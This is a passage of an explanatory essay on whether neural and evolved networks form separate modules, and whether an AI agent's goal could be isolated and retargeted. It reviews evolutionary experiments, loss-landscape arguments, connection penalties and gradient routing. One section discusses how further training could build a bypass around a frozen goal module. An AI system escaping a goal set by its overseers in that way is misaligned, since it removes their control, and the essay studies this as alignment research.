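Suppose an organism needs to increase each of two traits by 1, which puts it 1.414 from the ideal. A mutation that raises only the first trait by 0.1 reduces that distance by 0.069, while a mutation of the same overall size that raises both traits equally reduces it by 0.1. If only the first trait needed to change, these figures would be almost exactly reversed. Separate control of the traits therefore helps when they need to change separately but slows adaptation when they need to change together.

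The model also weakens the idea that modules help by preventing damage. The engineer Ingo Rechenberg found that evolution in a similar model is fastest when mutations are large enough that only about one in five is beneficial. The beneficial mutations then bring larger gains, and selection discards the harmful ones. Altenberg concluded that a lack of helpful mutations holds evolution back much more than having many harmful ones. This part of the argument doesn't carry over directly to gradient descent, which has no large population of failures to discard.

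Yeast can adapt through mutations that affect many traits. *Evolutionary adaptation proceeds through a small number of phenotypic modules* examines 774 yeast lineages in 12 drug environments. A few inferred traits account for the main patterns in how well the lineages grow, but the mutations affect nearly all of those traits at once. A simple set of traits therefore doesn't imply that each mutation affects only one of them.

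Altenberg's objection implies that the benefit of separating an agent's goals from its skills depends on what training changes. The separation speeds up adaptation if training changes the objective but not the skills it requires. The team's proposed navigation experiment is designed to meet this condition. But if each new objective also requires new skills, a network that can adjust both together may adapt faster than one that keeps them separate.

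### Room to move around an optimum

In the post of 1 October 2021, Wentworth also considered which solutions selection can find. If every design close to an excellent one performs terribly, mutation and gradient descent cannot reach the excellent one. Selection should therefore favour *broad* optima, where small changes to the weights do little harm, and Wentworth expected these to be modular.

The main reason was that modules have small interfaces. If a module has many weights but sends little information to the rest of the network, there should be many ways to change those weights without changing what it sends, and so without affecting the network's performance.

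A commenter replied that the whole network also fits this description, even if it has no modules. Suppose a network has 2,000 weights and a single output, and is trained on 50 examples. To a first approximation, keeping the output the same on every example imposes at most 50 conditions on a small change to the weights. That leaves at least 1,950 independent directions of change free, whether or not the network is modular. If the network consists of two modules with 1,000 weights each, and each module passes on one number per example, keeping both numbers the same imposes up to 100 conditions. The small interfaces therefore guarantee only 1,900 free directions, fewer than the 1,950 guaranteed without considering modules.

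### A determinant with the wrong sign

Wentworth backed up the intuition with some mathematics. Near an optimum, the loss is roughly a bowl. The *Hessian*, the table of the loss's second derivatives, describes how steeply the bowl curves. For two weights x and y, measured from the optimum, a simple bowl is

L = ½(x² + y²) + cxy.

Its Hessian has 1s on the diagonal and c off it, where c is the strength of the interaction between the weights. The determinant is 1 − c², which is largest when c = 0. Wentworth took a large determinant to mean a broad optimum, and concluded that optima are broadest when modules interact weakly.

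But larger second derivatives make the bowl steeper, so its low-loss region gets smaller. The points where the loss is below ε form an ellipse with area

2πε / √(1 − c²).

With c = 0 the area is 2πε, and with c = 0.9 it is about 2.3 times as large, which is the opposite of the printed conclusion. The area grows because interacting weights can compensate for each other. If x rises by 1 and y falls by 1, the loss is 1 without the interaction but only 0.1 with it. In larger networks too, adding interactions between modules can only enlarge the low-loss region, as long as the curvature within each module stays the same and the optimum remains a bowl.

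About a month before joining the Safety Camp, Bushnaq commented on the post that with just one weight, Wentworth's measure would make a more sharply curved peak broader, which "just seems exactly false". Wentworth replied that it was "embarrassingly plausible" that a sign error had made the whole argument wrong. Wentworth, who had been picturing long, thin peaks as narrow and round ones as broad, suspected that it was wrong to hold the diagonal entries fixed.

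A further comment suggested using the inverse of the Hessian, because its determinant increases with breadth. This preserves the conclusion only by changing what stays fixed. The diagonal of the inverse measures how far each weight can move within the low-loss region when the other weights compensate. If the inverse has 1 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, the region's area is less than half what it would be without an interaction. Interactions therefore make an optimum broader if each weight's own curvature stays fixed, but narrower if each weight's total range stays fixed. There is no obvious reason why selection would hold either one fixed.

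The team found some experimental support for the conclusion. In simple networks trained on the retina task, a small pattern-recognition problem, modular solutions seemed to be broader than non-modular ones. The team asked others to repeat the test with other tasks and network sizes, by nudging the weights of trained networks and measuring how quickly the loss rises. Even if modular solutions are reliably broader, training could still usually produce non-modular ones if those are far more numerous.

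### Counting the free directions

Bushnaq later returned to the question with a different measure of breadth. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, started from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models with redundant weights. As the permitted loss ε shrinks, the volume of the low-loss region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. The number λ is the *learning coefficient*, and a lower λ means a broader optimum. In the simplest cases,

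λ = ½(N − N_free),

where N is the number of weights and N_free is the number of independent ways to change them without affecting the loss. The theory predicts that learning is biased towards solutions with low λ. Both ellipses in the determinant example have λ = 1, so this measure doesn't depend on the disputed comparison between them.

Free directions count in full only if they don't interfere with each other. Suppose the loss is w₁²w₂² and both weights are 0. Changing either weight alone doesn't raise the loss, but changing both does, so the two directions count as only one. If the loss is instead w₁² and the network has two other weights, both of those can change by any amount without raising the loss, so they count as two.

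Modules that don't interact can't remove each other's free directions, so the numbers of free directions add up. If one module sends signals to another, only changes that preserve those signals are guaranteed not to interfere. Each additional signal therefore removes some freedom, and a strong connection removes more than a weak one. For example, if the permitted loss is 0.0001 and a signal passes through a weight of 0.1, the signal's mean squared change can be about 0.01, because 0.1² × 0.01 = 0.0001. At this level of precision, a connection with a weight well below 0.01 removes almost no freedom.

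This argument is better than the one about interfaces because it identifies something that interaction between modules can destroy. Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless described it as heuristic. Their calculation holds the connections between modules fixed, and varying them might create free directions that favour tangled networks. Real tasks might also have many more good tangled solutions than good modular ones, or no good modular ones at all. They knew of no compelling reason for tangled networks to have an advantage, but they could not conclude that more separated networks reliably have lower λ.

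There is also some evidence against a strong effect. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks trained on modular tasks learn non-modular solutions when their units have no noise, or noise that doesn't depend on a unit's activity. In nonlinear networks, modular wiring appears when the noise grows with a unit's activity. One commenter on the team's work had predicted that noise would favour modules, because broad solutions tolerate disturbances better. These results suggest that the kind of noise matters, and that a general need to tolerate disturbances isn't enough to produce modules.

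Charlie Steiner, in a comment on Wentworth's post, doubted that insensitivity to small changes is the right thing to look for. In the evolution of body plans, a small mutation can add a whole body segment, which is a large change but not necessarily a bad one. Modularity in this case seems to make small changes powerful. Retargeting needs the same property, because a small edit has to redirect the whole system without breaking it. Selection for broad optima alone would favour networks in which most small edits do very little.

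### Choosing a plan at run time

Another argument in Wentworth's post, taken from Hubinger and colleagues, is more directly about search. Finding a good strategy requires narrowing down the possibilities, and the amount of work is the number of times the set of possibilities must be halved. Training can do part of this work by building in a strategy, and the trained system can do the rest while it runs. Anything built in has to suit every environment the system will meet, but a choice made at run time can depend on what the system has observed.

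Suppose an agent has to reach a door that could be on any of 1,024 squares in a maze. If training builds in a route to one square, the agent reaches the door in only one of the 1,024 possible mazes. An agent that observes where the door is and then plans a route can reach it in all of them. The more the environments vary in ways the agent can observe, the more it gains by choosing its target at run time.

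This is a good reason to expect capable agents to use their observations, but they could do that without searching. The agent could store 1,024 routes and look up the right one. If the maze also had 20 walls that might or might not be there, the agent would need about a billion routes, and a network of limited size would have to compute the route instead of looking it up. It could still do that with rules of thumb rather than by comparing plans, as Shah expected.

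A search also would not have to take its target as an input. The door's position varies in this example, but the agent is always looking for a door, so a planner with "door" built into every step would do just as well as one that takes the target as an input. Training would favour the separate input only if the objective varied too, and the agent could find out which objective currently applied.

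A commenter on the Safety Camp team's first post imagined a soil micro-organism that lives for about a week, so some generations are born in winter and others in summer. Evolution could give it a season sensor that triggers the right behaviour, and then its genome wouldn't have to change with the seasons. In the team's experiments, selection instead had to rework the network after every change of task, and the commenter saw no strong reason to expect modules from that. Bushnaq thought the two situations were closely related, because in both most of the machinery is shared and one part has to differ. But an organism with a sensor carries both behaviours all the time, so it more closely resembles an agent that takes its goal as an input.

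Researchers have formalised only part of the argument. In the Gooder Regulator Theorem, a system must delay a decision until it receives crucial data, and this forces it into an agent-like arrangement. Wentworth noted that the theorem relies on a somewhat artificial limit on the information the system can carry forward, and doesn't explicitly include a selection process. He thought a full formal version of the argument was a promising research direction.

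### What a capable agent has to remember

Nayebi's theorem starts from an agent's measured performance, which selection can act on. The agent makes bets about its environment, such as whether it will see a door if it turns left twice. It bases each bet on the question and on its memory of its *history*, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. In the corollary on informational modularity, one block of questions, or tests, might be about doors and another about keys. The full bound that Nayebi proved for every block i is

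qᵢ ≤ 2δ / (pᵢ c(γ)), where c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- γ is the margin that makes a bet clear-cut. After one history, the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ, and after the other, at most ½ − γ.
- qᵢ is the probability that the agent's memory is identical for two randomly drawn histories although a randomly drawn test from block i calls for opposite, clear-cut bets. The two histories end in the same observation, so the agent can't tell them apart just by looking.
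- δ is the agent's average shortfall, or regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of winning. The average covers both histories in each pair and tests from every block.
- pᵢ is the share of tests that come from block i.
- c(γ) is the regret from making the wrong bet at margin γ.

Let γ = 0.25, and suppose the event has a 75% chance after one history and a 25% chance after the other. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way, so it will be right after one history and wrong after the other. When it is wrong, it wins 25% of the time instead of 75%, so its regret is 1 − 25/75 = 2/3, which is c(0.25). Its average regret over the two histories is half of that, or 1/3. Betting at random gives the same average. Each pair of histories the agent confuses therefore adds at least a minimum amount of regret, so an agent with low regret can't confuse many of them.

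If block i supplies a tenth of the tests (pᵢ = 0.1) and the average regret is 0.001, then

qᵢ ≤ (2 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 2/3) = 0.03.

The memory can confuse such histories in at most 3% of cases. For a block that supplies only one test in a thousand, the same formula gives a limit of 300%, which rules out nothing. So an agent can be excellent on average and still forget information its tests rarely require.

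The bound leaves a lot of freedom in where the memory keeps things. Suppose an agent has to remember whether a door is on the left or the right, and whether a key is red or blue. Here are three ways to store the two facts.

| Door and key | Two separate units | Two mixed units | One unit, arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, red | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1 |
| Left, blue | 1, −1 | 0, 2 | 3 |
| Right, red | −1, 1 | 0, −2 | 2 |
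| Right, blue | −1, −1 | −2, 0 | 0 |

All three memories distinguish all four situations, so qᵢ is zero for both blocks and each memory satisfies the theorem perfectly. But they would respond very differently to editing. With separate units, editing the first unit can change the door without affecting the key. The mixed units hold the sum and the difference of the separate ones, so each carries information about both facts, but raising both by 2 still moves the door from right to left and leaves the key alone. With the arbitrary code, moving the door from right to left requires adding 3 if the key is blue and subtracting 1 if it is red, so no fixed change works for both key colors.

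Another of Nayebi's corollaries shows the same limitation. If two agents have almost no regret on the same tests and remember nothing unnecessary, each one's memory must be translatable into the other's. The three memories in the table meet this condition, since each is a relabelling of the others. Nayebi suggested that "modular specialization" should emerge across architectures as AI systems become more capable, but that is a stronger claim than the corollary supports.

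In real networks, the task alone doesn't determine the layout, because details of the network's design also affect it. Saha and colleagues found separate functions only in combinations of units when they trained networks with an activation curve called tanh. When they used a curve called softplus on the same tasks, separate functions showed up even in single units.

The theorem is also about facts, not goals. In Nayebi's set-up the agent receives each bet as an input, so it never has to store what it is supposed to achieve. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines a harder case, in which the agent has to infer its current context from its own experience, and what its memory must encode to do so. Under Nayebi's related corollary about hidden regimes, if a hidden condition reverses the right answer to the same test, a good agent's memory has to track that condition. An agent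 whose objective changed without notice would face a similar demand. This is a reason to look for readable goal information (version 6) in agents trained that way, but not a reason to expect it in a separate part.

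## Did changing tasks, connection costs or special training produce separate parts?

The best-known test of changing tasks uses an artificial retina four pixels wide and two pixels high. Each pixel is on or off, which gives 256 possible images. On each side, the experimenters choose certain four-pixel patterns to count as objects. The network receives all eight pixels and, depending on the task, must detect whether both sides contain an object ("L and R") or whether at least one side does ("L or R").

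An engineer would probably build a detector for each side and a final unit to combine their outputs. Suppose each detector outputs 1 if it finds an object and 0 if it doesn't, and the final unit outputs 1 when the sum of the two exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the network computes "L and R", and lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it compute "L or R" without changing either detector.

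In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved small neural networks on this task with a genetic algorithm. When the goal was always "L and R", the networks were not modular. When the goal kept switching between "L and R" and "L or R", they reported networks much like those an engineer would design, with a module for each side and a small final part. Only the final part had to change when the goal switched. They suggested that repeated switching guides the population to a region where good networks for both goals lie close together, and that this region contains the modular networks.

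They found the same thing in circuits built from simple logic gates. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a circuit that has to compute (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Under this fixed goal, evolution produced a non-modular circuit of 10 gates. When the middle operation switched between AND and OR every 20 generations, it produced a circuit of 11 gates, with two XOR modules and a third module for the AND or OR. Selection for compactness alone would not have favoured this slightly larger circuit. The same laboratory also studied these circuits in *Facilitated Variation* (2008), where fixed goals again gave non-modular designs, with or without crossover.

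The final part of these systems resembles a goal module because it is small and changing it changes what the system computes without harming the detectors. But it only combines two answers, using "and" or "or". The network does not plan, and no threshold setting would make it do something new, such as counting the lit pixels.

### Why alternating goals can favour modules

Kashtan and colleagues wanted to understand the effect without relying on simulations, so they built a model simple enough to solve on paper. In its smallest version, a 2 × 2 table of connection strengths, A, turns two inputs v into two outputs Av. If u is the output the goal calls for, the fitness is

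F = F₀ − |Av − u|² − ε(a₁₁² + a₁₂² + a₂₁² + a₂₂²),

where F₀ is the highest possible benefit, the second term penalises errors, and the last is a small cost for strong connections.

Suppose the goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). The first output is a₁₁ + a₁₂, so any two strengths that add up to 1 work. A modular system would set a₁₁ to 1 and a₁₂ to 0, making the first output depend only on the first input. But setting both to ½ halves the cost, from 1² + 0² = 1 to ½² + ½² = ½. Under a constant goal, the system therefore ends up mixing its inputs.

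If the goal alternates with a second one, turning (1, −1) into (1, −1), the system must also satisfy a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1. Only a₁₁ = 1 and a₁₂ = 0 meet both conditions, so the system moves quickly towards this modular solution. Under a constant goal, the error disappears fast, but the system then drifts slowly along the line of equally accurate solutions, at a speed set by the tiny penalty ε. In the laboratory's simulations of logic circuits, the speed-up from alternating goals grew roughly as T^0.7, where T is the number of generations needed under a fixed goal. A goal that takes ten times as long as another when fixed therefore gets about five times the speed-up.

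The model matters for AI because its system climbs the gradient of the fitness function, which is the same as gradient descent on the negative of that function. Kashtan and colleagues got similar results with genetic algorithms.

They describe the smallest version as a degenerate case, though, because the modular table satisfies both goals at once. Once the system has found that table, it doesn't have to change when the goal does. Alternating the goals helps by supplying a second example of the same function, and a trainer could get the same result by presenting both examples together. Such a system has separate skills, but no part of it represents which goal is current.

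The modules also last only as long as the alternation. If the goal stops changing, the system drifts back to mixing its inputs.

### A replication that mostly failed

The AI Safety Camp team tried to reproduce the retina experiment in 2022. Its networks were non-modular under both the fixed and the alternating goal, even when the team varied the mutation rate, the population size and the selection strategy.

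The team said only that the replication had "mostly" failed, because it wasn't exact. Kashtan and Alon had used a particular method to choose which networks became parents, and the team used simpler ones. The team thought this shouldn't matter if changing goals are as general a cause of modularity as the 2005 paper suggested. It also left out the logic circuits, because the neural networks were easier to implement and closer to machine learning. It later listed the circuit experiment among those it hoped someone else would run, and said Kashtan still had the original code and seemed happy to share it. No exact replication of either experiment seems to have appeared since.

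In an earlier study, *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) had evolved networks on the same retina task as Kashtan and Alon, with nearly the same mutations but a different selection algorithm. Alternating goals did produce modular networks, although the effect was weak when the goal changed too slowly. This makes it unlikely that the 2005 result was a fluke. It looks more like a real effect that depends on details of the set-up, which is still a problem for anyone who wants a general law.

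Other simulations support the same conclusion. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) noted in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (2013) found that modular goals lead to modular structure if mutations multiply the strength of a connection, but not if they add to it. A connection of 0.01 stays negligible if a mutation raises it by 10%, but adding 0.1 makes it eleven times as strong, so additive mutations keep reconnecting the modules. Gradient descent also changes weights by addition, which is not encouraging, but its steps aren't random, so the result may not apply.

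Simulated gene networks give mixed results too. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), the target alternated as hosts and parasites adapted to each other, and modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters, even when only half of the relevant genes took part. But *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018) selected gene networks for two patterns of activity rather than one, and the average modularity score rose from −0.16 to 2.46. The increase was larger in networks that started with fewer connections.

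### Charging for connections

Clune and colleagues were mainly interested in a different explanation. Connections in a brain take up space and energy, so natural selection directly favors removing those that don't bring enough benefit to justify it. Clune and colleagues suspected that modularity is a side effect of this pressure to remove connections.

They tested the idea on the retina task with the goal fixed at "L and R". Each network had eight inputs, up to 14 hidden units in three layers, and one output. Half of the runs selected for performance alone. The other half also selected for a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, but this cost affected selection only a quarter of the time. Each treatment had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks per generation.

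They then took networks that had mastered one goal and switched them once to the other. The table gives medians, except in the two rows that count how often a structure appeared.

| Measure | Performance and connection cost | Performance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 98% |
| Modularity score of the wiring | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Left and right inputs belong to different modules | 56% of runs | 0% |
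| One unit solves the left side perfectly and another the right | 39% of runs | 0% |
| Generations to adapt from "L and R" to "L or R" | 3 | 65 |
| Generations to adapt from "L or R" to "L and R" | 12 | 222.5 |

The connection cost therefore produced modules even though the goal stayed the same, and the modular networks coped much better with a change they had not encountered before. This fits the Safety Camp team's suspicion that repeated alternation had favoured tangled networks tuned to one particular switch, because selection cannot favour such networks when the switch is unexpected and happens only once.

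The connection cost even improved performance, perhaps because evolution had fewer connections to tune. Clune and colleagues searched separately for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly across the range, including many non-modular ones with high connection costs, which helps explain why selection for performance alone doesn't produce modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular.

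When mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them, the networks did not become modular or even end up with fewer connections. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length worked about as well as the original connection cost. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up by an overlapping group, found that connection costs also lead to modules made of smaller modules.

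In 44% of the runs with a connection cost, the left and right inputs did not end up in different modules. The cost also raised the modularity score even when the task was to decide whether any four of the eight pixels were on, which requires information from all eight at once. High scores can therefore come from keeping connection costs low rather than from dividing the work.

These results are only partly relevant to version 3 of the hope, that training conditions can make goals separate. The separated parts were detectors, which are skills, not goals. Evolution still had to find the new rule for combining the detectors' outputs after each switch. The networks were also small, with at most 129 adjustable numbers.

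### Random goals and two handwritten digits

A reader tried a small version of the Safety Camp team's proposed remedy, random goals that never repeat, and posted the results under the team's list of experiments. The reader joined pairs of digits side by side into single images and trained two groups of networks on them for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. One group was always trained to compute x + y, where x and y are the digits. The other was trained to compute ax + by, and every 10 epochs the reader drew new nonzero whole numbers between −8 and 8 for a and b. In the last 10 epochs a and b were both 1, so the two groups finished on the same task.

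If a network reads the digits in separate parts, changing one digit should leave many of its activations alone. The reader therefore kept one digit fixed, swapped the other for a random digit, and calculated

d = |v − w| / √(|v||w|),

where v and w are the lists of activations before and after the swap, |v − w| is the distance between them, and |v| and |w| are their lengths. A lower d was meant to indicate a more modular network. The fixed task gave 0.68 ± 0.02 and the changing task 0.55 ± 0.05, with about four networks in each group. Once or twice, a network with changing goals failed to learn anything at all.

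This is a drop of about 20%, but it might have nothing to do with modularity. Suppose a hypothetical network has four units, two for the left digit and two for the right. Its activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) for one image and (1, 0, 0, 1) after the right digit changes. The distance between these vectors is √2, and each has length √2, so d = 1 even though the network is as modular as it could be.

Adding a fifth unit whose activation is always 2 leaves the distance at √2 but increases both lengths to √6, so d falls to 0.58. The activations are now more alike because they share a constant part, but the network is no more modular than before.

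The measure can also miss a complete loss of modularity. Suppose we replace the first and third of the four units with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and do the same with the second and fourth. Every unit now responds to both digits, but d is still exactly 1, because the mixing is a rotation, which leaves all lengths and distances unchanged. If the mixed network also had the always-on unit, it would score better than the original modular one.

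The reader also disliked the measure, and said the real obstacle was finding a way to measure modularity. Dividing by the distance the activations move when *both* digits change would remove the effect of the constant unit, which adds nothing to either distance, but the measure still wouldn't detect the rotation. To show that separate parts of the network handled the two digits, someone would have to disable one part and check that the network could still read one digit but not the other.

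One group had also practised the final task for 100 epochs and the other for only 10, so a difference in activations could just reflect how settled the networks were. The experiment is a reasonable first try, but we can't tell from it whether goals that never repeat produce modules.

### Which penalties work under gradient descent?

Engineers already penalise large weights when they train neural networks, so it is natural to ask why this doesn't make the networks modular. The two-input model gives part of the answer. Suppose an output can use one connection of strength 1 or two connections of strength ½. Here is what each choice costs under four kinds of penalty:

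| Penalty | One connection of 1 | Two connections of ½ | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 1 | 2 | One connection |
| Sum of log(1 + strength) | 0.69 | 0.81 | One connection |
| Sum of strengths | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Sum of squared strengths | 1 | 0.5 | Two connections |

Clune and colleagues penalised every connection equally, regardless of its strength, which favours the single connection. The most common penalty in machine learning, the sum of the squared connection strengths (L2 regularisation, or weight decay), favours mixing in this example.

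Qian, Liang and Fiete tested several penalties in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. They trained networks by gradient descent to compute four unrelated functions, each of a single input. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 units, and every unit in one layer could connect to every unit in the next. An ideal network would have four separate channels, but a network can also mix the inputs in its early layers and unmix them later, and there are far more ways to do that.

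Squared weights gave no modules, as the table would suggest. The sum of absolute strengths gave networks with few connections in a shallow test, but those connections weren't arranged in modules. Penalising the units' activity did produce modules but also left some units permanently inactive. The penalty that worked best combined the two:

penalty = Σ (weight × activation)²,

summed over all connections, where the activation is that of the unit sending the signal. Qian and colleagues derived it from their earlier finding that noise produces modules if it grows with a unit's activity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, is noise of this type, and it also encouraged modules when it switched off 5% of the units at a time.

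They also tried tasks in which two of the four channels had to mix. The networks mixed them in only one layer, at the beginning or the end depending on the task, and kept them separate in every other layer. This is mildly encouraging for goal modules, because a goal has to interact with an agent's skills somewhere, and these results suggest that a network can confine an interaction to one place if training penalizes mixing enough.

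But the method needs a lot of data. The network can learn that an output doesn't depend on some input only from examples that nearly match in all the other inputs, and these become rare as the number of inputs grows. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as D × mᴰ, where D is the number of separate subtasks and m is the number of examples one subtask would need. If m is 10, four subtasks take about 40,000 examples, and eight take about 800 million. If people built in the right division from the start, about 10 would be enough.

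That estimate assumes a learner that could learn any function and has no information about where the divisions lie. Large AI systems train on data with much more structure than the estimate assumes. Still, it means designers can't rely on a penalty to find a division they know nothing about, at least not efficiently.

### An agent that has to fetch a key

Another way to encourage modules is to give the units positions in space and penalize long connections more. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which adds to the loss a penalty proportional to each connection's strength times its length. The method also swaps the positions of units during training when that shortens the wiring. Without swaps, a network that already performed well with long connections would tend to keep them. *Growing Brains* (2023) extended the method to recurrent networks and arranged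 the hidden units in a 20 × 20 grid.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied a similar penalty to agents trained by reinforcement learning, so their experiments bear much more directly on the alignment researchers' hopes. The agents moved around small grids in three environments. In two of them, one two-dimensional and one three-dimensional, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. In the third, the grid contained two keys, and an input specified which one the agent should fetch. Each agent's network had two hidden layers of 32 units.

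The key environment closely resembles the navigation experiment that the Safety Camp team had sketched in the hope of getting a goal module. The networks divided into modules, but each module handled movement along one axis, such as left and right or up and down. Soligo and colleagues checked this by setting all the weights in a module to −50, which effectively disabled it. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in one three-dimensional network, and up and down moves by 95% in one key-fetching network. The separation was less clean under a weaker penalty, where disabling one module cut left and right moves by only 42%.

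These modules are skills, and the input that identified the key fed both of them however strong the penalty was. This makes sense in this task, because the agent needs the keys' horizontal positions to move left or right, their vertical positions to move up or down, and the identity of the key it wants for both. The two calculations share only that identity, so a separate part that first worked out the target would save little wiring and might even add some. A connection cost could favour a shared goal module if finding the target took a lot of computation that every skill could then use, but fetching one of two visible keys takes hardly any.

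People can retarget this agent by changing its input, but only between the two keys it trained with. Giving an agent its goal explicitly therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will handle the goal in one place, or that anyone could use the input to specify an objective the agent wasn't trained on.

At the penalty where modules first appeared, the agents' success rate fell by an average of only 0.8% in the key environment, compared with 11.4% in the two-dimensional obstacle environment and 12.5% in the three-dimensional one. Training took 17% longer on average, although the finished networks had at most about a tenth as many parameters as ordinary ones. The penalty was meant to make the agents easier to understand, but it evidently also changed which information they used. Networks under a strong penalty relied more on the position of the goal and less on the positions of obstacles,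 which may help explain the larger drops in the obstacle environments.

Soligo and colleagues did find a practical use for the simpler networks. They trained an agent to play the video game Pong, and its sparse network had a strong connection to the input for the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent always followed the ball, so the agent could use the paddle to locate the ball, which would fail against a different opponent. They removed that input and retrained the agent, and it played almost as well. Pong is simple enough that the network had only one module, so the benefit came from having few connections rather than separate parts.

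### Choosing the parts in advance

If training doesn't put the boundary in the right place, developers can try to impose one. The most direct method is to reward a high modularity score. *Modularity in NEAT Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Munn, 2022) tested this on standard control problems, using an evolutionary algorithm that changes a network's layout as well as its weights. The reward did not improve the networks' fitness. Without it, the networks still became steadily more modular, even after their performance had stopped improving. Munn found that the best level of modularity depended heavily on other properties of the network, so developers can't just aim for as much as possible. Rewarding the score also doesn't determine what the modules will do, as the non-modular retina task illustrates.

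Developers can also build the modules themselves. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, trained a recurrent network on a memory task while gradually adding modules. The modular network trained faster than an equivalent non-modular one, generalised better and was more robust to some kinds of disturbance. Modules therefore don't have to reduce performance, but these modules served the agent's memory and had nothing to do with its goals.

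*Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets developers decide what a part will learn. As Soligo and colleagues point out, it requires people to specify both a set of parameters and the data that should affect them. Ordinary gradient descent lets every example change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − α mᵢ(x) ∂L/∂wᵢ,

where mᵢ(x) is 1 if example x may change weight wᵢ and 0 if it may not. (Values in between weaken the change.) The network still uses all its weights to produce an answer, but each kind of example leaves its mark only where the developers allow.

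Developers could use this on an agent that collects coins and keys by letting episodes with coins change only region A, and episodes with keys only region B. If it works, deleting region A should stop the agent collecting coins. But region A will contain everything the agent learned from those episodes, including how to recognise a coin, how to steer towards one, and the preference for having it. The developers could then choose between two behaviours, each with its own goal and skills, but they couldn't combine the goal of one with the skills of the other.

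Sharing the skills would require a finer division, in which developers let examples about preferences change one region and examples about navigation change another. It's hard to say which examples those would be, because an agent that walks to a coin and gets a reward uses its preference and its navigation in the same episode. Developers could perhaps use episodes in which the goal differs but the route is the same, so that any difference in what the agent should do comes from the goal. That might work in a small grid, but in a realistic environment a different goal usually requires different skills too.

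Gradient routing has an important advantage over penalties because developers know where to look for a given function. If a penalty produces modules, somebody still has to find out what they do, and they may correspond to the axes of a grid rather than the goals and skills the developers hoped for. With routing, the developers assign the function first and then only have to check whether the trained network matches the assignment.

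### Can a network work around a frozen part?

Version 5 of the hope requires a separate goal that stays in control while the rest of the system learns. None of these experiments froze a goal and then trained the rest of the agent to become much more capable, but some show what happens to modules when the conditions that produced them change.

The modules in Kashtan and colleagues' model disappear when the goals stop alternating, because new connections between the modules raise fitness. Freezing the weights inside a goal module would not prevent this, since the new connections would be outside it and could bypass the module or change the signals it receives.

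In the other experiments, something kept the modules in place. Clune and colleagues continued to penalize connections after they switched the goal, so their networks' quick adaptation doesn't show that the modules would survive without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues dropped their penalty for the last third of training, but they had first removed the weakest connections. Removing them probably made it harder for the modules to reconnect, and this works only if the system doesn't need those connections to become more capable.

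Gradient routing protects a boundary only while the mask is on. Once ordinary training resumes, any example can change any weight, including weights that could duplicate what the routed part does. To keep the mask on, people must keep sorting the examples correctly as the system learns to do things they may not understand. Even then, the unmasked regions may learn something equivalent to the goal from other examples that happen to require it.

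A permanent connection cost might help, since building a new goal circuit would add to the penalty while the frozen one is already there. Suppose the reward in the second phase slightly favours a different goal, and a bypass serving that goal would need 20 new connections and improve the agent's score by 0.5. At a penalty of 0.01 per connection, the bypass adds a total penalty of 0.2, so training will favour it. At 0.03 per connection, the total is 0.6, which outweighs the gain. But the penalty also applies to new skills, so a penalty high enough to protect the frozen goal could stop the system from growing. A skill that needs 100 connections and adds 2 to the score would be worth learning at the lower rate, where the penalty is 1, but not at the higher rate, where it is 3.

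## Are ordinary trained networks modular, and can modularity be measured?

Engineers train most networks on one fixed objective, with no alternating goals, penalties on connections or gradient routing. Version 1 of the hope is that goals still become separate parts of these networks. Researchers can't check this from a wiring diagram, because in many trained networks every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. They need a numerical measure of how far a network divides into parts, and a good one has been hard to find.

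### Two triangles joined by an edge

The most widely used measure is the *Q score*, which comes from the study of networks of all kinds, such as friendships. Kashtan and Alon used a version of it in their retina experiments. Given a proposed division into modules, Q compares the connections inside the modules with the number to expect if the same connections ran at random:

Q = (1/2E) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2E) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ).

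Here E is the number of connections (edges), Aᵢⱼ is 1 if points i and j are connected and 0 if they aren't, and kᵢ is the number of edges at point i. The last factor is 1 if i and j are in the same module and 0 otherwise. Each module contributes the share of all edges that lie inside it, minus the square of its share of all edge ends.

Suppose six points form two triangles, and one extra edge joins a corner of one triangle to a corner of the other. There are seven edges and so 14 edge ends. If each triangle is a module, it contains three of the seven edges and seven of the 14 ends, so

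Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 0.86 − 0.5 ≈ 0.36.

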